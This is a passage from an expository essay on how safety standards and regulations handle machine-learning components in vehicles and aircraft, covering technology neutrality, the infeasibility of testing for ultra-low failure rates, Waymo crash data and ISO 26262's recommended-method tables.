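# Technology-neutral and architecture-specific safety standards for learning systems

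## What a safety standard can fix, and what it can leave open

A safety standard is a document that sets out what a product's makers must do, or what the product must be like, before others will accept it as safe enough to use. Cars and aircraft have had such standards for decades, and most of them took shape when engineers wrote all software by hand. Some of the functions on which safety depends now use machine learning, in which a computer derives a system's behaviour from examples. Burton (2024), in *Navigating the Evolving Landscape of Safety Standards*, observes that setbacks in the first attempts to deploy automated vehicles widely have shown the need for an industry consensus on good practice. A committee writing down such a consensus has to decide how much to specify, because a standard that names today's techniques will go out of date with them, while one that names none may require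 very little.

### Who writes the rules

A regulation is a binding rule issued by a legislature or government agency, and a manufacturer that ignores it can lose the right to sell its product. Governments also make some regulations jointly, as when they vote on the text of United Nations vehicle regulations at a forum in Geneva.

Committees of engineers write safety standards, and many of these engineers work for the companies that will use them. The committees work within bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards institutes, or UL Standards & Engagement, a US non-profit. A standard binds nobody by itself, but it gains force when a customer puts it into a contract, a court uses it to judge whether engineering was careful, or a regulator refers to it.

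Guidance is a regulator's explanation of how it interprets a regulation and what evidence its staff expect. A means of compliance is a method the regulator accepts for meeting a legal requirement. A document that began as something else, such as an industry standard, can become a means of compliance. For example, DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, comes from RTCA, a private American association. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, has stated in guidance that following DO-178C is an acceptable way, though not the only way, to show that software satisfies its regulations.

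European product law uses a variant of this arrangement, in which the legislature states broad requirements and standards bodies work out the detail. The law presumes that a product conforms if it follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes this approach, and *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) describes Europe's product safety regime as the structure at the Act's core. A legislature can keep technical terms out of its own text in this way only because the standards bodies supply them.

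### How a learned model differs from written code

An engineer could hand-code a camera system to read speed-limit signs. The program would find a red ring in the image, crop the area inside it, compare that area with stored pictures of numerals, and report the best match. The engineer can then link each requirement to specific code and tests, which is called traceability. If the system has to recognise the 60 sign, a reviewer can point to the stored "60", the lines that do the comparison, and the test that exercises them. Traceability also reduces retesting after a repair, because the reviewer can see which other functions use the altered lines and repeat only the tests for those.

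A learned model has no such addresses. Its developer chooses a mathematical function f(x, w), where x is the image and w is a list of adjustable numbers, the weights, often many millions of them. The developer then collects n images x_i with their correct answers y_i, and an algorithm searches for the weights that make the average error small:

minimise over w: (1/n) · Σ L(f(x_i, w), y_i)

Here L measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. The model's behaviour therefore comes from the data. Training the same program on photographs from a country with different signs produces a different product, without any change to the code.

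The weights also do not trace to requirements, since no single weight represents "60". Avionics, automotive and machine-learning experts discussed this gap in April 2024 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, as reported in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024). A requirement describes objects by their meaning, while a deep neural network (a model made of many layers of simple weighted sums) processes them as collections of pixels. The participants called the mapping between the two an open challenge and thought formal modelling of neural networks was unlikely to become feasible.

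Finally, retraining usually changes all of a model's weights. Each step shifts them slightly in the direction that lowers the error, w ← w − η∇L, where η is the size of the step. Suppose the model misreads faded 60 signs, so the developer adds a thousand pictures of faded signs and trains it again. The new model may read those signs correctly but misread some of the 80 signs that the old one got right. Comparing the two lists of weights will not normally reveal this, so the developer has to test the whole function again.

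The model architecture is the form of f. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image and combines the results from neighbouring patches. A transformer cuts its input into pieces and computes, for each pair of pieces, how much one should influence the other. Replacing one architecture with the other is a bigger change than retraining, because the old weights don't correspond to anything in the new function. The learning paradigm is a separate choice. In supervised learning, as above, the examples come with correct answers. Unsupervised learning looks for structure in data without them. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights according to a reward for the results of the model's actions. Learning may stop before the product goes on sale or continue while it is in use.

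The system architecture, meaning the sensors, computers and backup functions around the model, may stay the same through all of this, and it matters a great deal for safety. A sign reader that misreads one sign in 200 may be harmless if it lights a symbol on the dashboard and dangerous if it sets the car's speed. The Dagstuhl participants called a "safety metric for ML" a contradiction, since safety is a property of the system. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that the participants preferred to speak of performance metrics for the component, which somebody must then connect, by argument, to the safety of the vehicle.

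### What a requirement addresses

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of an organisation's work at which they intervene: planning, acting or output. Technology-based regulation intervenes at the acting stage and prescribes equipment or steps. Performance-based regulation intervenes at the output stage and sets a level of result. Management-based regulation, which they thought the literature had neglected, intervenes at the planning stage and requires the firm to study its own hazards and design its own measures against them.

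Their example from the food industry shows how this works. American meat inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to adopt a scheme called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. A plant lists the hazards at every stage after food arrives, identifies the points where it can control them, sets a limit for each point, decides how and how often to check it, and plans what to do when a check fails. The regulation leaves the limits and techniques to the plant. Inspectors may read the plan and all its records and take their own samples. Nobody has to approve the plan in advance, but a plant with a deficient plan violates the regulation.

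Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for such rules where harm is expensive to measure and firms differ from one another or keep changing their technology. The first condition makes performance rules impractical, and the second makes any prescribed technique a bad fit for many firms. The second condition clearly holds for makers of learned systems, but whether the first does needs more argument.

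Firms may also write plans and not carry them out. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act requires large users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but it does not require them to implement the plan. The hope is that firms will find improvements worth making as they prepare it. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the benefits of management-based regulation remain potential until the regulator finds a way to make firms include the public goal in their planning and then act on it.

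Safety standards can be placed on a scale based largely on these three stages. A method requirement names a design, coding or testing technique, much as technology-based regulation does. A process objective requires an activity to achieve a stated aim but leaves the choice of technique open, much like management-based regulation. An outcome requirement concerns how the finished system behaves or how much harm it causes.

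A trained model has no close parallel in a meat plant. It is a file that engineers can copy, freeze and measure before anyone installs it in a vehicle. A requirement can therefore apply directly to the file, for instance by limiting the model's error rate on a set of test images or how much its answer changes when an image gets slightly darker. These measurements are proxies for harm. Coglianese and Lazer allow performance-based rules to rest on proxies that correlate well with the harm in question, but for a learned model that correlation needs to be proved.

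### How narrowly a requirement names technology

A separate scale ranks requirements by how specific they are to a technology. The narrowest fit only one model architecture. Broader ones fit one learning paradigm, all machine learning, or any implementation, including handwritten code. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2021) advises policymakers to drop the term "AI" and define the scope of a rule by the main sources of risk: technical approaches such as reinforcement learning, applications such as facial recognition, and capabilities such as physical interaction with the surroundings. Only the technical approaches have a place on this scale, since a rule for an application such as facial recognition can apply unchanged to every technique for recognising faces.

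Whether a rule governs outcomes or the developer's work does not determine whether it is technology-neutral. Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, come close to equating the two scales when they treat neutrality, in rules against harmful side effects, as a synonym for performance standards. The clauses in the following table, invented for the sign reader, show why the scales need separating.

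| What the clause addresses | Broad wording | Narrow wording |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Two engineers who did not design the reader shall review its design. | The developer shall repeat the tests with each convolutional filter switched off in turn. |
| Process | The developer shall identify the conditions in which the reader fails and show how the vehicle copes with each. | The developer shall show that the labels on the training images are correct. |
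| Trained model | The model shall read 99.5% of the signs in a test set that played no part in training. | No part of the transformer shall give more than half its attention to pixels outside the sign. |
| Outcome | The vehicle shall not exceed the posted limit by more than 5 km/h for longer than three seconds. | The vehicle shall slow down for every sign that the detector reports with a confidence above 0.9. |

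The broad process clause applies equally to stored pictures of numerals, to a convolutional network and to a technique that nobody has yet thought of. The narrow outcome clause concerns what the car does on the road and mentions no architecture at all. Yet it presupposes a separate detector that reports signs one by one, each with a score. A single network that converts camera images directly into speed commands has no detector and produces no scores. (In the row for the trained model even the broad wording reaches only as far as machine learning, since hand-written code has no training set.)

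Unstated assumptions about technology are harder to find in a rule than the name of a technology. Maxwell and Bourreau give an example from radio. Since 2009 EU law has required spectrum licences, with limited exceptions, to leave the choice of technology to the operator. But engineers still have to set the width of the spectrum blocks, the gaps between them and the tolerable level of interference, and they do so with one or more technologies in mind. Their decisions largely determine what an operator can deploy, even when the licence names no technology.

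### Three senses of technology neutrality

Much of the legal writing on technology neutrality concerns telecommunications, the internet and copyright, where the term has never had a single meaning. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, found that its advocates used it in different senses. Craig, in *Technological Neutrality*, quotes Reed's remark that legislators had reached their consensus in "an almost complete absence of any clear understanding" of the term. Craig also sets out the categories from Koops (2006), *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*: some uses of the term concern the purpose of a rule, others its consequences for technology, and others legislative technique. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, identify three interpretations, which are used here.

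One sense of technology neutrality is equal duties, meaning that techniques that do the same job carry the same obligations. Another is that the law favours no technique and leaves the choice to firms and their customers. Europe deliberately departed from this in the 1990s, when it imposed the GSM standard for mobile telephones to create a single market for handsets. The remaining sense is durability, meaning that a text can survive technical change. An EU directive of 2002 defined electronic communications networks, in essence, as systems that convey signals by electromagnetic means, and Meyers and colleagues credit that wording with accommodating many later technologies.

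These senses can conflict. A duty to explain every reading of a sign, worded the same for everyone, is easy to meet for a system that compares signs with stored numerals but may be impossible for a deep network, so equal duties can favour one technique. Koops's analysis, as Craig presents it, leaves room for different rules where the effects of technologies differ. Judges also have trouble applying neutrality. In a 2006 Canadian case about a newspaper's electronic database, the majority and the dissenters on the Supreme Court both invoked media neutrality and reached opposite results.

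Durability has its own critics. The legal scholar Brad Greenberg studied the American Copyright Act, which covers any medium "now known or later developed", and Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, summarises the four problems that Greenberg found:

- Prediction: legislators cannot know what it will cost to apply an old rule to a new technology.
- Penumbra: a broad rule has wide blurred edges, and they stay blurred because everyone supposes that a neutral law needs no updating.
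- Perspective: results depend on how a court looks at a technology. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying, but courts found different grounds for liability because the designs differed.
- Pretence: treating new technology like old may simply protect the firms that built the old.

Greenberg would replace the general rule with specific categories of technology and have an agency decide what belongs in them. Linford agrees with most of Greenberg's account of the problem but doubts the solution, because a list of narrow categories has many unclear boundaries where the general rule had one. This objection seems to apply to safety standards too. If a standard gives each model architecture its own chapter, every hybrid of two architectures will cause a dispute about which chapter governs it.

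Koops sees a trade-off between making legislation abstract enough to last and making it concrete enough to tell people where they stand. One way to achieve both is to put general principles in the statute and detail in instruments that are easier to revise. A lack of detail is hardest on small firms. Maxwell and Bourreau note that these firms can easily follow a rule that requires a certain component, but may not know which technology will satisfy a rule that states only the result.

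Marco Almada's doctoral thesis at the European University Institute in Florence defines technology-neutral regulation as delegation, in which the legislature gives someone else the power to determine what the law requires of a given technology. The AI Act offers a small example. Meyers and colleagues remark that the Commission's guidelines on what counts as an AI system are less neutral than the Act they interpret. The Act left out technical content that was still needed, so the Commission supplied it in the guidelines.

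### Four fates of a requirement

*Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (2025) notes that AI arguably poses larger risks to society than telecommunications, where the principle first evolved. This affects how much neutrality is worth, because a misjudged neutral rule for brakes injures people, whereas one for telephone networks distorts a market. None of the three senses of neutrality requires a rule to protect anyone. A clause that said only "the developer shall consider safety" would satisfy all three, because it would impose equal duties, favour no technique and outlast every architecture.

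A different test is therefore necessary: suppose that one architecture replaces another, and ask what becomes of the requirement.

A safety standard written for an older system may still test the right thing in a newer one. For example, the speeding limit in the table is as good a check on the new car as on the old one.

A requirement in a safety standard may become vacuous when applied to a learning system, meaning that the system can meet it whether or not it is safe. The usual example is code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. Many neural networks run the same lines for every image, so a single test can bring coverage close to 100%.

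A safety standard may become impossible to meet, even for a safe system. For example, the developer of a deep network could not comply with a clause that obliged them to trace each element of the software to a requirement.

A requirement written for one architecture may also stop applying when the architecture changes. If a developer replaces a convolutional network with a transformer, there are no convolutional filters to switch off, and the developer has no substitute requirement to meet.

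A ratio makes the distinction sharper. A requirement separates safe systems from unsafe ones to the extent that safe ones meet it more often:

R = P(meets the requirement | safe) / P(meets the requirement | unsafe)

If 90% of safe sign readers would pass and 30% of unsafe ones would, R is 3, and a pass is real evidence of safety. For a vacuous requirement, both probabilities are near 1, so R is also near 1 and a pass is almost no evidence. For an impossible requirement, both are near 0, so safe and unsafe products alike are kept off the market. Nobody has these probabilities for a real standard, so the ratio is only an aid to thinking. But it does show that a requirement can be more or less vacuous, because almost any single requirement will let some unsafe systems through.

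These outcomes also differ in how soon people notice them. A manufacturer who faces an impossible requirement will complain at once. If a clause no longer applies, a careful reader can find the gap by comparing the text with the product. A vacuous requirement is likely to go unnoticed the longest, because testing against it still produces accurate reports and certificates.

Whether a clause still applies after a change in technology depends on the change. The clause about correct labels still applies when a developer replaces a convolutional network with a transformer, as long as both learn from labelled images, but not when the developer switches to reinforcement learning and has no labels.

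### Integrity levels

Standards for cars and aircraft assign each function an integrity level, a grade that rises with the harm its failure could cause, and require more rigour at higher levels.

In cars, the grades are the Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL) of ISO 26262, the main standard for failures in vehicle electronics. For each hazard, engineers rate the severity of the possible injuries (1 to 3), how often the driving situation arises (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for the driver or others to avert the harm (1 to 3). The standard's table amounts to adding these ratings, with a total of 10 giving ASIL D, 9 giving C, 8 giving B and 7 giving A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. A sign reader that only lights a symbol will rate lower than one that controls the speed, even if both use the same model, because the driver can ignore a symbol.

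Aviation's Development Assurance Levels (DAL) are lettered in the opposite order, from E for functions whose failure has no effect on safety to A for those whose failure could be catastrophic. DO-178C sets 26 objectives for software at level D and 71 at level A.

An integrity level sets how much of the prescribed work a developer must do, and often how independent the checkers must be. It does not measure how often the software fails. The grading is based on the assumption that more of this work makes a product safer. That assumption fails when a requirement is vacuous, because the developer will carry out the test more thoroughly at ASIL D than at ASIL A, and at greater expense, without learning more.

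## Why standards do not simply measure outcomes

The simplest safety rule for a self-driving car would be that it may kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Because this rule names no technique, it would still apply after any change of model architecture, and there would be little need for integrity levels. But regulators and customers mostly want to know whether a car meets the limit before it goes on sale, and for the gravest harms, finding out takes more testing than any manufacturer can carry out.

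### How long a test has to be

Suppose a system fails at random, at a steady average rate of r failures per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is then e^(−rt). An engineer who wants to show that the true rate is no higher than r runs the system for t hours and sees no failure. Had the rate been higher than r, so clean a run would have had a probability below e^(−rt). The engineer can claim the result with confidence C once that probability has fallen to 1 − C:

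e^(−rt) = 1 − C, which gives t = −ln(1 − C) / r

Because −ln(0.05) is about 3, a test at 95% confidence must last about three times as long as the average time between failures that it is meant to establish.

Aviation authorities usually want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, or r = 10^−9. The test then takes 3 billion hours, which is about 342,000 years for one computer, or 342 years for a thousand computers running continuously. A much shorter test would provide almost no evidence that a system meets this standard. A system that fails once in a million hours, a thousand times too often, would still pass a 1,000-hour test 99.9% of the time.

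Measuring outcomes directly is easier for cars, but still impractical. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning per mile. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour.

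That is the best case, and a single death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. A manufacturer will usually want to show that its car is better than a human driver, which is harder. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the car's true fatality rate is 20% lower, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. A 5% improvement would require 215 billion miles. The human benchmark also changes over time; in 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

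More frequent harms take much less driving to measure. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and a system could be shown to match that rate by driving 3.9 million miles without one. A developer could therefore test compliance with an outcome rule for injuries or minor crashes in months, at least in principle.

All of these figures assume that the test resembles later use. Three million miles of driving in Arizona provide very little evidence about how the system performs in snow. The system must also stay the same throughout, because the formula describes one rate r, not an average over several versions.

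### Ways around the arithmetic

Engineers have looked for shortcuts. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA's Langley Research Center, examined the main ones in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

A reliability growth model uses a program's debugging record to predict how often it will fail after repairs. Each bug tends to take longer to find than the one before, and the model extends that trend. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a probability of about 3 × 10^−15. On the fitted trend, the experimental program would reach that level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take some 340,000 years. For the five other programs in the data, finding the last bug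 would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Redundancy can make a system more reliable, but the gain depends on how often its components fail together, which is hard to measure. Suppose separate teams write three versions of a program and the versions vote, so that the system fails only when at least two are wrong together. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, the voted system fails about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than independence would allow. Testing cannot practically establish independence either. According to Butler and Finelli, if coincident errors occur once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably reveal none, and the team will then credit the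 system with a reliability hundreds of times too high. The same concern applies to two neural networks trained on much the same images.

Accelerated testing works for some equipment. If a program receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for a very demanding target drops from over a million years to 1.3 years. A camera model in a moving car already processes many images a second, so accelerated testing doesn't help there.

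Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning, which updates a prior belief in light of evidence. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure should put the probability of surviving another s hours at t/(t + s), which is only 50% for another t hours. An assessor who finishes a feasible test believing that the failure rate is 10^−9 per hour must have been nearly convinced beforehand by something other than the test.

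### What process rules can claim

Standards committees looked for evidence of safety in the developer's work. The committee behind DO-178B, the 1992 predecessor of DO-178C, judged that the available methods for estimating the probability of software errors were not reliable enough. It therefore set objectives for planning, reviewing and testing, and tied them to integrity levels.

Defenders of outcome rules reply that nobody has measured what the process rules achieve either. No study shows that software built to level A fails less than once in a billion hours, and by the arithmetic above none could. Even the relative benefits of individual techniques are uncertain. At level A, developers must show by test that each condition in a program's decisions can change the result by itself. This is very expensive, and researchers have had trouble establishing how much it improves safety. Littlewood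 and Strigini's research agenda, *Software Reliability and Dependability* (2000), called for "some rigour" in the use of evidence about process. The problem persists, and *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) starts from the observation that intensive and expensive analyses in support of very low accident probabilities "are so often wrong", which it does not attribute to bad intent.

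The reply should lower confidence that a certificate at level A means 10^−9. But a three-billion-hour test is still impossible, so an outcome rule has no advantage at the highest severities. The reply is stronger where a rate can be measured. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though not in every case. Because quantification will not always work, standards are unlikely to require it, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

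Process rules have a track record in aviation. When software has contributed to airliner crashes, the fault has generally been in its requirements, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and not in code that departed from them. This is weak evidence, since aviation has many other safeguards and nobody has compared outcomes with and without the standard. But it is most of the available evidence, and almost all of it comes from handwritten code. A process rule trusted because of experience with one technology becomes much less credible when the technology changes, even if it still applies as written.

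Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose an experimental check on a theory of what process evidence contributes. In the theory, following a standard gives an assessor some probability p₀ that the software contains no dangerous fault at all. If it does contain one, it fails on each demand with some probability f. The chance of surviving n demands is then

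p₀ + (1 − p₀)(1 − f)^n

The first term does not shrink however long the system runs. An assessor who is 99% sure that the system has no faults can be 99% sure that it will never fail, without having measured any failure rate. Early operation without failures then addresses the second term, because the worst faults would already have caused failures. This is an attractive explanation of why process rules might work, but it does not apply to a learned model, because nobody expects a network that reads road signs to be free of faults. Its developer hopes only that errors are rare and that the rest of the car can cope with them.

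### What a large fleet can show

Kalra and Paddock asked what a manufacturer could show before selling anything. Ten years later, Waymo has driven the miles commercially. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

The company's analysis counts every crash involving one of its cars, regardless of fault, and compares the total with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance. The human figures come from police reports and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. The company then weights them by where its cars drive, because crash rates differ greatly within a city. About 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, so the company raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction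 in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

The counts and intervals below follow from the published reductions, treating the human rate as known exactly.

| Crash outcome | Driverless cars | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

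The sample is large enough that chance does not explain the injury result, but the average human driver may not be a good benchmark, since that average includes drunk drivers and old cars. An insurance study by Swiss Re and the company, over 25 million miles, also used the newest human-driven vehicles as a benchmark and still found 90% fewer claims for bodily injury. The evidence remains limited because the human mileage data do not separate night from day and none of the cities has much snow.

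*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found a smaller effect on a broader class of crash. The researchers read the accounts of 977 incidents that operators of highly automated vehicles had reported to the federal government from mid-2021 to 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. On that basis, driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same places and years. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, and others ran into them 40% less often.

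Teoh and colleagues had to limit their comparison to one company because no other operator publishes adequate mileage data, and no national rule requires operators to do so. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which requires no mileage data but cannot show how often a fleet crashes. A regulator that wanted to enforce an outcome rule on every operator would first have to require them all to report mileage.

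Waymo still has too few miles to compare its fatality rate statistically with that of human drivers, which is the reason it gives for not reporting deaths separately. Even 271 million miles without a death would fall just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to show a lower rate. Their calculation also uses the national fatality rate for human drivers, which differs from the rate on the city streets where Waymo operates.

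Still, the data show that some outcomes, such as injuries, can be measured. But this is possible only once the cars are on the road, so measurement is more useful for in-service monitoring than for approval.

### When a new version loses the old evidence

The 271 million miles were driven by many releases of the software, on more than one generation of hardware. Waymo says it pools them because smaller portions would have less statistical power, and notes that researchers routinely pool several manufacturers' systems to judge a technology such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is a legitimate way to estimate the service's effect on road safety, which is Waymo's aim. It doesn't show whether next month's software is safe, and Waymo doesn't claim that it does. Although Waymo has the best outcome data in the industry, it doesn't approve its software on those data alone. It tests each new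 configuration against acceptance criteria, with a safety case to justify the method.

Waymo had earlier published the same analysis for 220.6 million miles through March 2026, so subtracting it from the newer one gives an estimate for the spring quarter. If the company did not revise its older figures in between, its cars had 27 injury crashes over 50.7 million miles, against about 161 expected. That is 83% fewer, with an interval of roughly 76% to 89%. A single quarter of driving is now enough to confirm a large reduction in injury crashes.

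If an update doubled the injury rate and the whole fleet ran it, about 15 million miles of driving after release, or four weeks at the spring's pace, would give a better than 80% chance of detecting the change. For the same chance of detecting a doubling in serious injuries, the fleet would need to drive about 900 million miles, which would take more than four years, if three crashes reflect the true rate. By then the developer would have replaced the software many times.

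Strictly, a new version starts with no miles, because it is a different function with its own unknown rate. But it would be odd to discard a car's whole record because one map entry was corrected. The difficulty is deciding how much of the old record to count. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) addresses a related problem for insurers, who must set a premium when a fleet moves into conditions unlike those of its past. The title refers to an actuarial technique that blends a customer's own record with a wider estimate, giving the record more weight as relevant experience accumulates.

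Conservative Bayesian inference is a stricter method, developed largely by the same group of researchers around Littlewood and Strigini. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a full prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors could defend one. In the conservative version the assessor commits only to a single statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than ε". The method then searches all priors that agree with the statement and adopts the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. Suppose that the assessor has prior confidence θ in ε and wants to show that the rate is no higher than some larger value p. After t miles without a failure, the worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε and everything else just above p. The confidence that remains is

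θe^(−εt) / [θe^(−εt) + (1 − θ)e^(−pt)]

If p is the human fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and ε is a tenth of it, an assessor who starts at 90% confidence needs 76 million fatality-free miles to reach 95%. One who starts at 50% needs 300 million, and one who starts at 10% needs 524 million. Good prior evidence greatly reduces the driving needed, but it must exist before the driving starts.

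An old version's record can help to justify θ for the new version if there is reason to think the new version is at least as good, but none of the old miles count toward the new version's t miles. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that the old version met the target and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. The chance that either belief is wrong is at most 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the new version meets the target. If the assessor is only 50% confident that the new version is no worse, that lower bound falls to 45%, and the old miles lose most of their value as evidence.

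The developer's support for the claim of "no worse" therefore matters, and its strength depends on the change. After a small repair to handwritten code, the developer can use traceability to support the claim, but after retraining, the only support is a comparison of the two versions' test results. The claim is even harder to support for a new model architecture, because the test cases may have been chosen for the old network's weaknesses, and the new one may fail on images the old one handled well. Some of the old evidence is still useful. The brakes are the same, and the developer can test the new model on the old road recordings, although the miles driven with the old model no longer count as a safety record.

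Bishop argues in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that a fleet can be acceptably safe without an extremely low initial failure rate. Operators correct faults as they appear, and other safeguards stop many failures from becoming accidents, so each fault does limited harm over the life of the fleet. The argument holds only if repairs remove faults without adding new ones, and retraining a learning system doesn't guarantee that.

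### Outcome rules in practice

Cary Coglianese's *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017) found that the near-universal praise for outcome rules rested largely on theory and conjecture, because researchers had produced little evidence of how the rules perform. Two well-documented failures show that these rules can fail even when harm is far easier to measure than one death in 100 million miles.

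American emission rules limit the nitrogen oxides a car may emit per mile. Manufacturers choose how to meet the limit, but the standard laboratory test runs the car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised this sequence from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the limit. The scheme came to light because researchers at West Virginia University measured cars' emissions while driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen said that about 11 million vehicles worldwide contained the software. Seven makers of heavy diesel engines had settled similar charges with the American government in 1998.

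The limit was sound, but the test was so predictable that engineers could design a product to pass it without meeting the limit. With a learned model, this can happen without any dishonesty. If a developer trains on scenarios that resemble the official ones, training will lower the error on those scenarios whether or not it lowers the error elsewhere, and nobody will find a line of code that detects the test.

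New Zealand had trouble checking whether buildings met a standard based on outcomes. Its Building Act of 1991 replaced detailed construction rules with a code of required results. Walls, for instance, had to keep out water that could damage the building, by whatever means the builder chose. Local councils and private certifiers competed to approve the designs. Over the next decade builders put up thousands of homes with smooth, sealed cladding, narrow eaves and untreated timber frames. Rain got in behind the cladding and could not drain away, and the frames rotted. A government-commissioned estimate in 2009 put the damage at about 42,000 homes and NZ$11 billion.

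Here again the required result was the right one. But a leak takes years to show, so whoever approved a house had to predict from drawings and product claims whether it would stay dry. In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), the political scientist Peter May traced the failure to weak accountability, since the code gave builders and certifiers new freedom without adequate means of holding them to the results. In 2004 New Zealand passed a new Building Act, which introduced licences for builders and accreditation for the authorities that approve their plans. An official who approves a new model architecture for a car is in much the same position as those who approved the houses, since the rare failures will appear long after the decision.

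## ISO 26262: tables of recommended methods

ISO 26262 takes nearly the opposite approach to New Zealand's building code, which fixed the result and left the methods to the builder. The standard, which covers vehicle software, is based on the idea that enough rigour in development reduces the risk from software failure to an acceptable level. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) calls this the safety assurance principle.

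### From a hazard to a list of methods

A car that brakes by itself when its camera detects an obstacle might brake hard on a motorway with nothing in front of it and be hit by the car behind. Suppose the engineers give this hazard the top ratings for severity (3) and exposure (4), and the middle rating for controllability (2) because the driver behind may manage to stop. The ratings add up to 9, which gives ASIL C. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by the Qualcomm engineers Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), also rates some kinds of unintended braking ASIL C. It rates unintended airbag deployment ASIL D and the loss of both rear lights ASIL A.

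The engineers then write a safety goal, such as "the car shall not brake hard without cause", and derive requirements from it for the system, the hardware and finally the software. Each derived requirement normally inherits the goal's ASIL, so the code that determines when to brake must meet ASIL C.

A learned component can fall entirely outside this process. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed a hands-off driving feature that might switch on where it should not. Because the driver remains responsible for the car, the feature received no ASIL in the hazard analysis. Yet the perception software could cause harm without any malfunction, by misjudging the road. ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, and a companion standard, SOTIF, deals with systems that work as designed but not well enough.

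Where there is an ASIL, the engineers turn to Part 6, on software, whose current edition is ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). For most stages of the work it has a table with methods in the rows and the four ASILs in the columns. A double plus means highly recommended, a single plus means recommended, and "o" means no recommendation either way. These rows come from the tables on writing and checking individual units of code:

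| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recursion (routines that call themselves) | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Walk-through of the code | ++ | + | o | o |
| Inspection of the code | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Static code analysis | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Formal verification (mathematical proof) | o | o | + | + |
| Fault injection test | + | + | + | ++ |
| Statement coverage | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Branch coverage | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
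| MC/DC coverage | + | + | + | ++ |

### The provision for other methods

Developers may depart from the tables. They can leave any requirement unmet if they show that it does not apply, or if they justify the omission and the justification passes an evaluation. Where a table numbers its rows 1a, 1b, 1c, as all those quoted above do, the rows are alternatives. The developer must then apply an appropriate combination of methods, "independent of whether they are listed in the table or not", and explain why the combination satisfies the requirement. The first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), already contained this provision, and the 2018 text adds that a single method may be enough.

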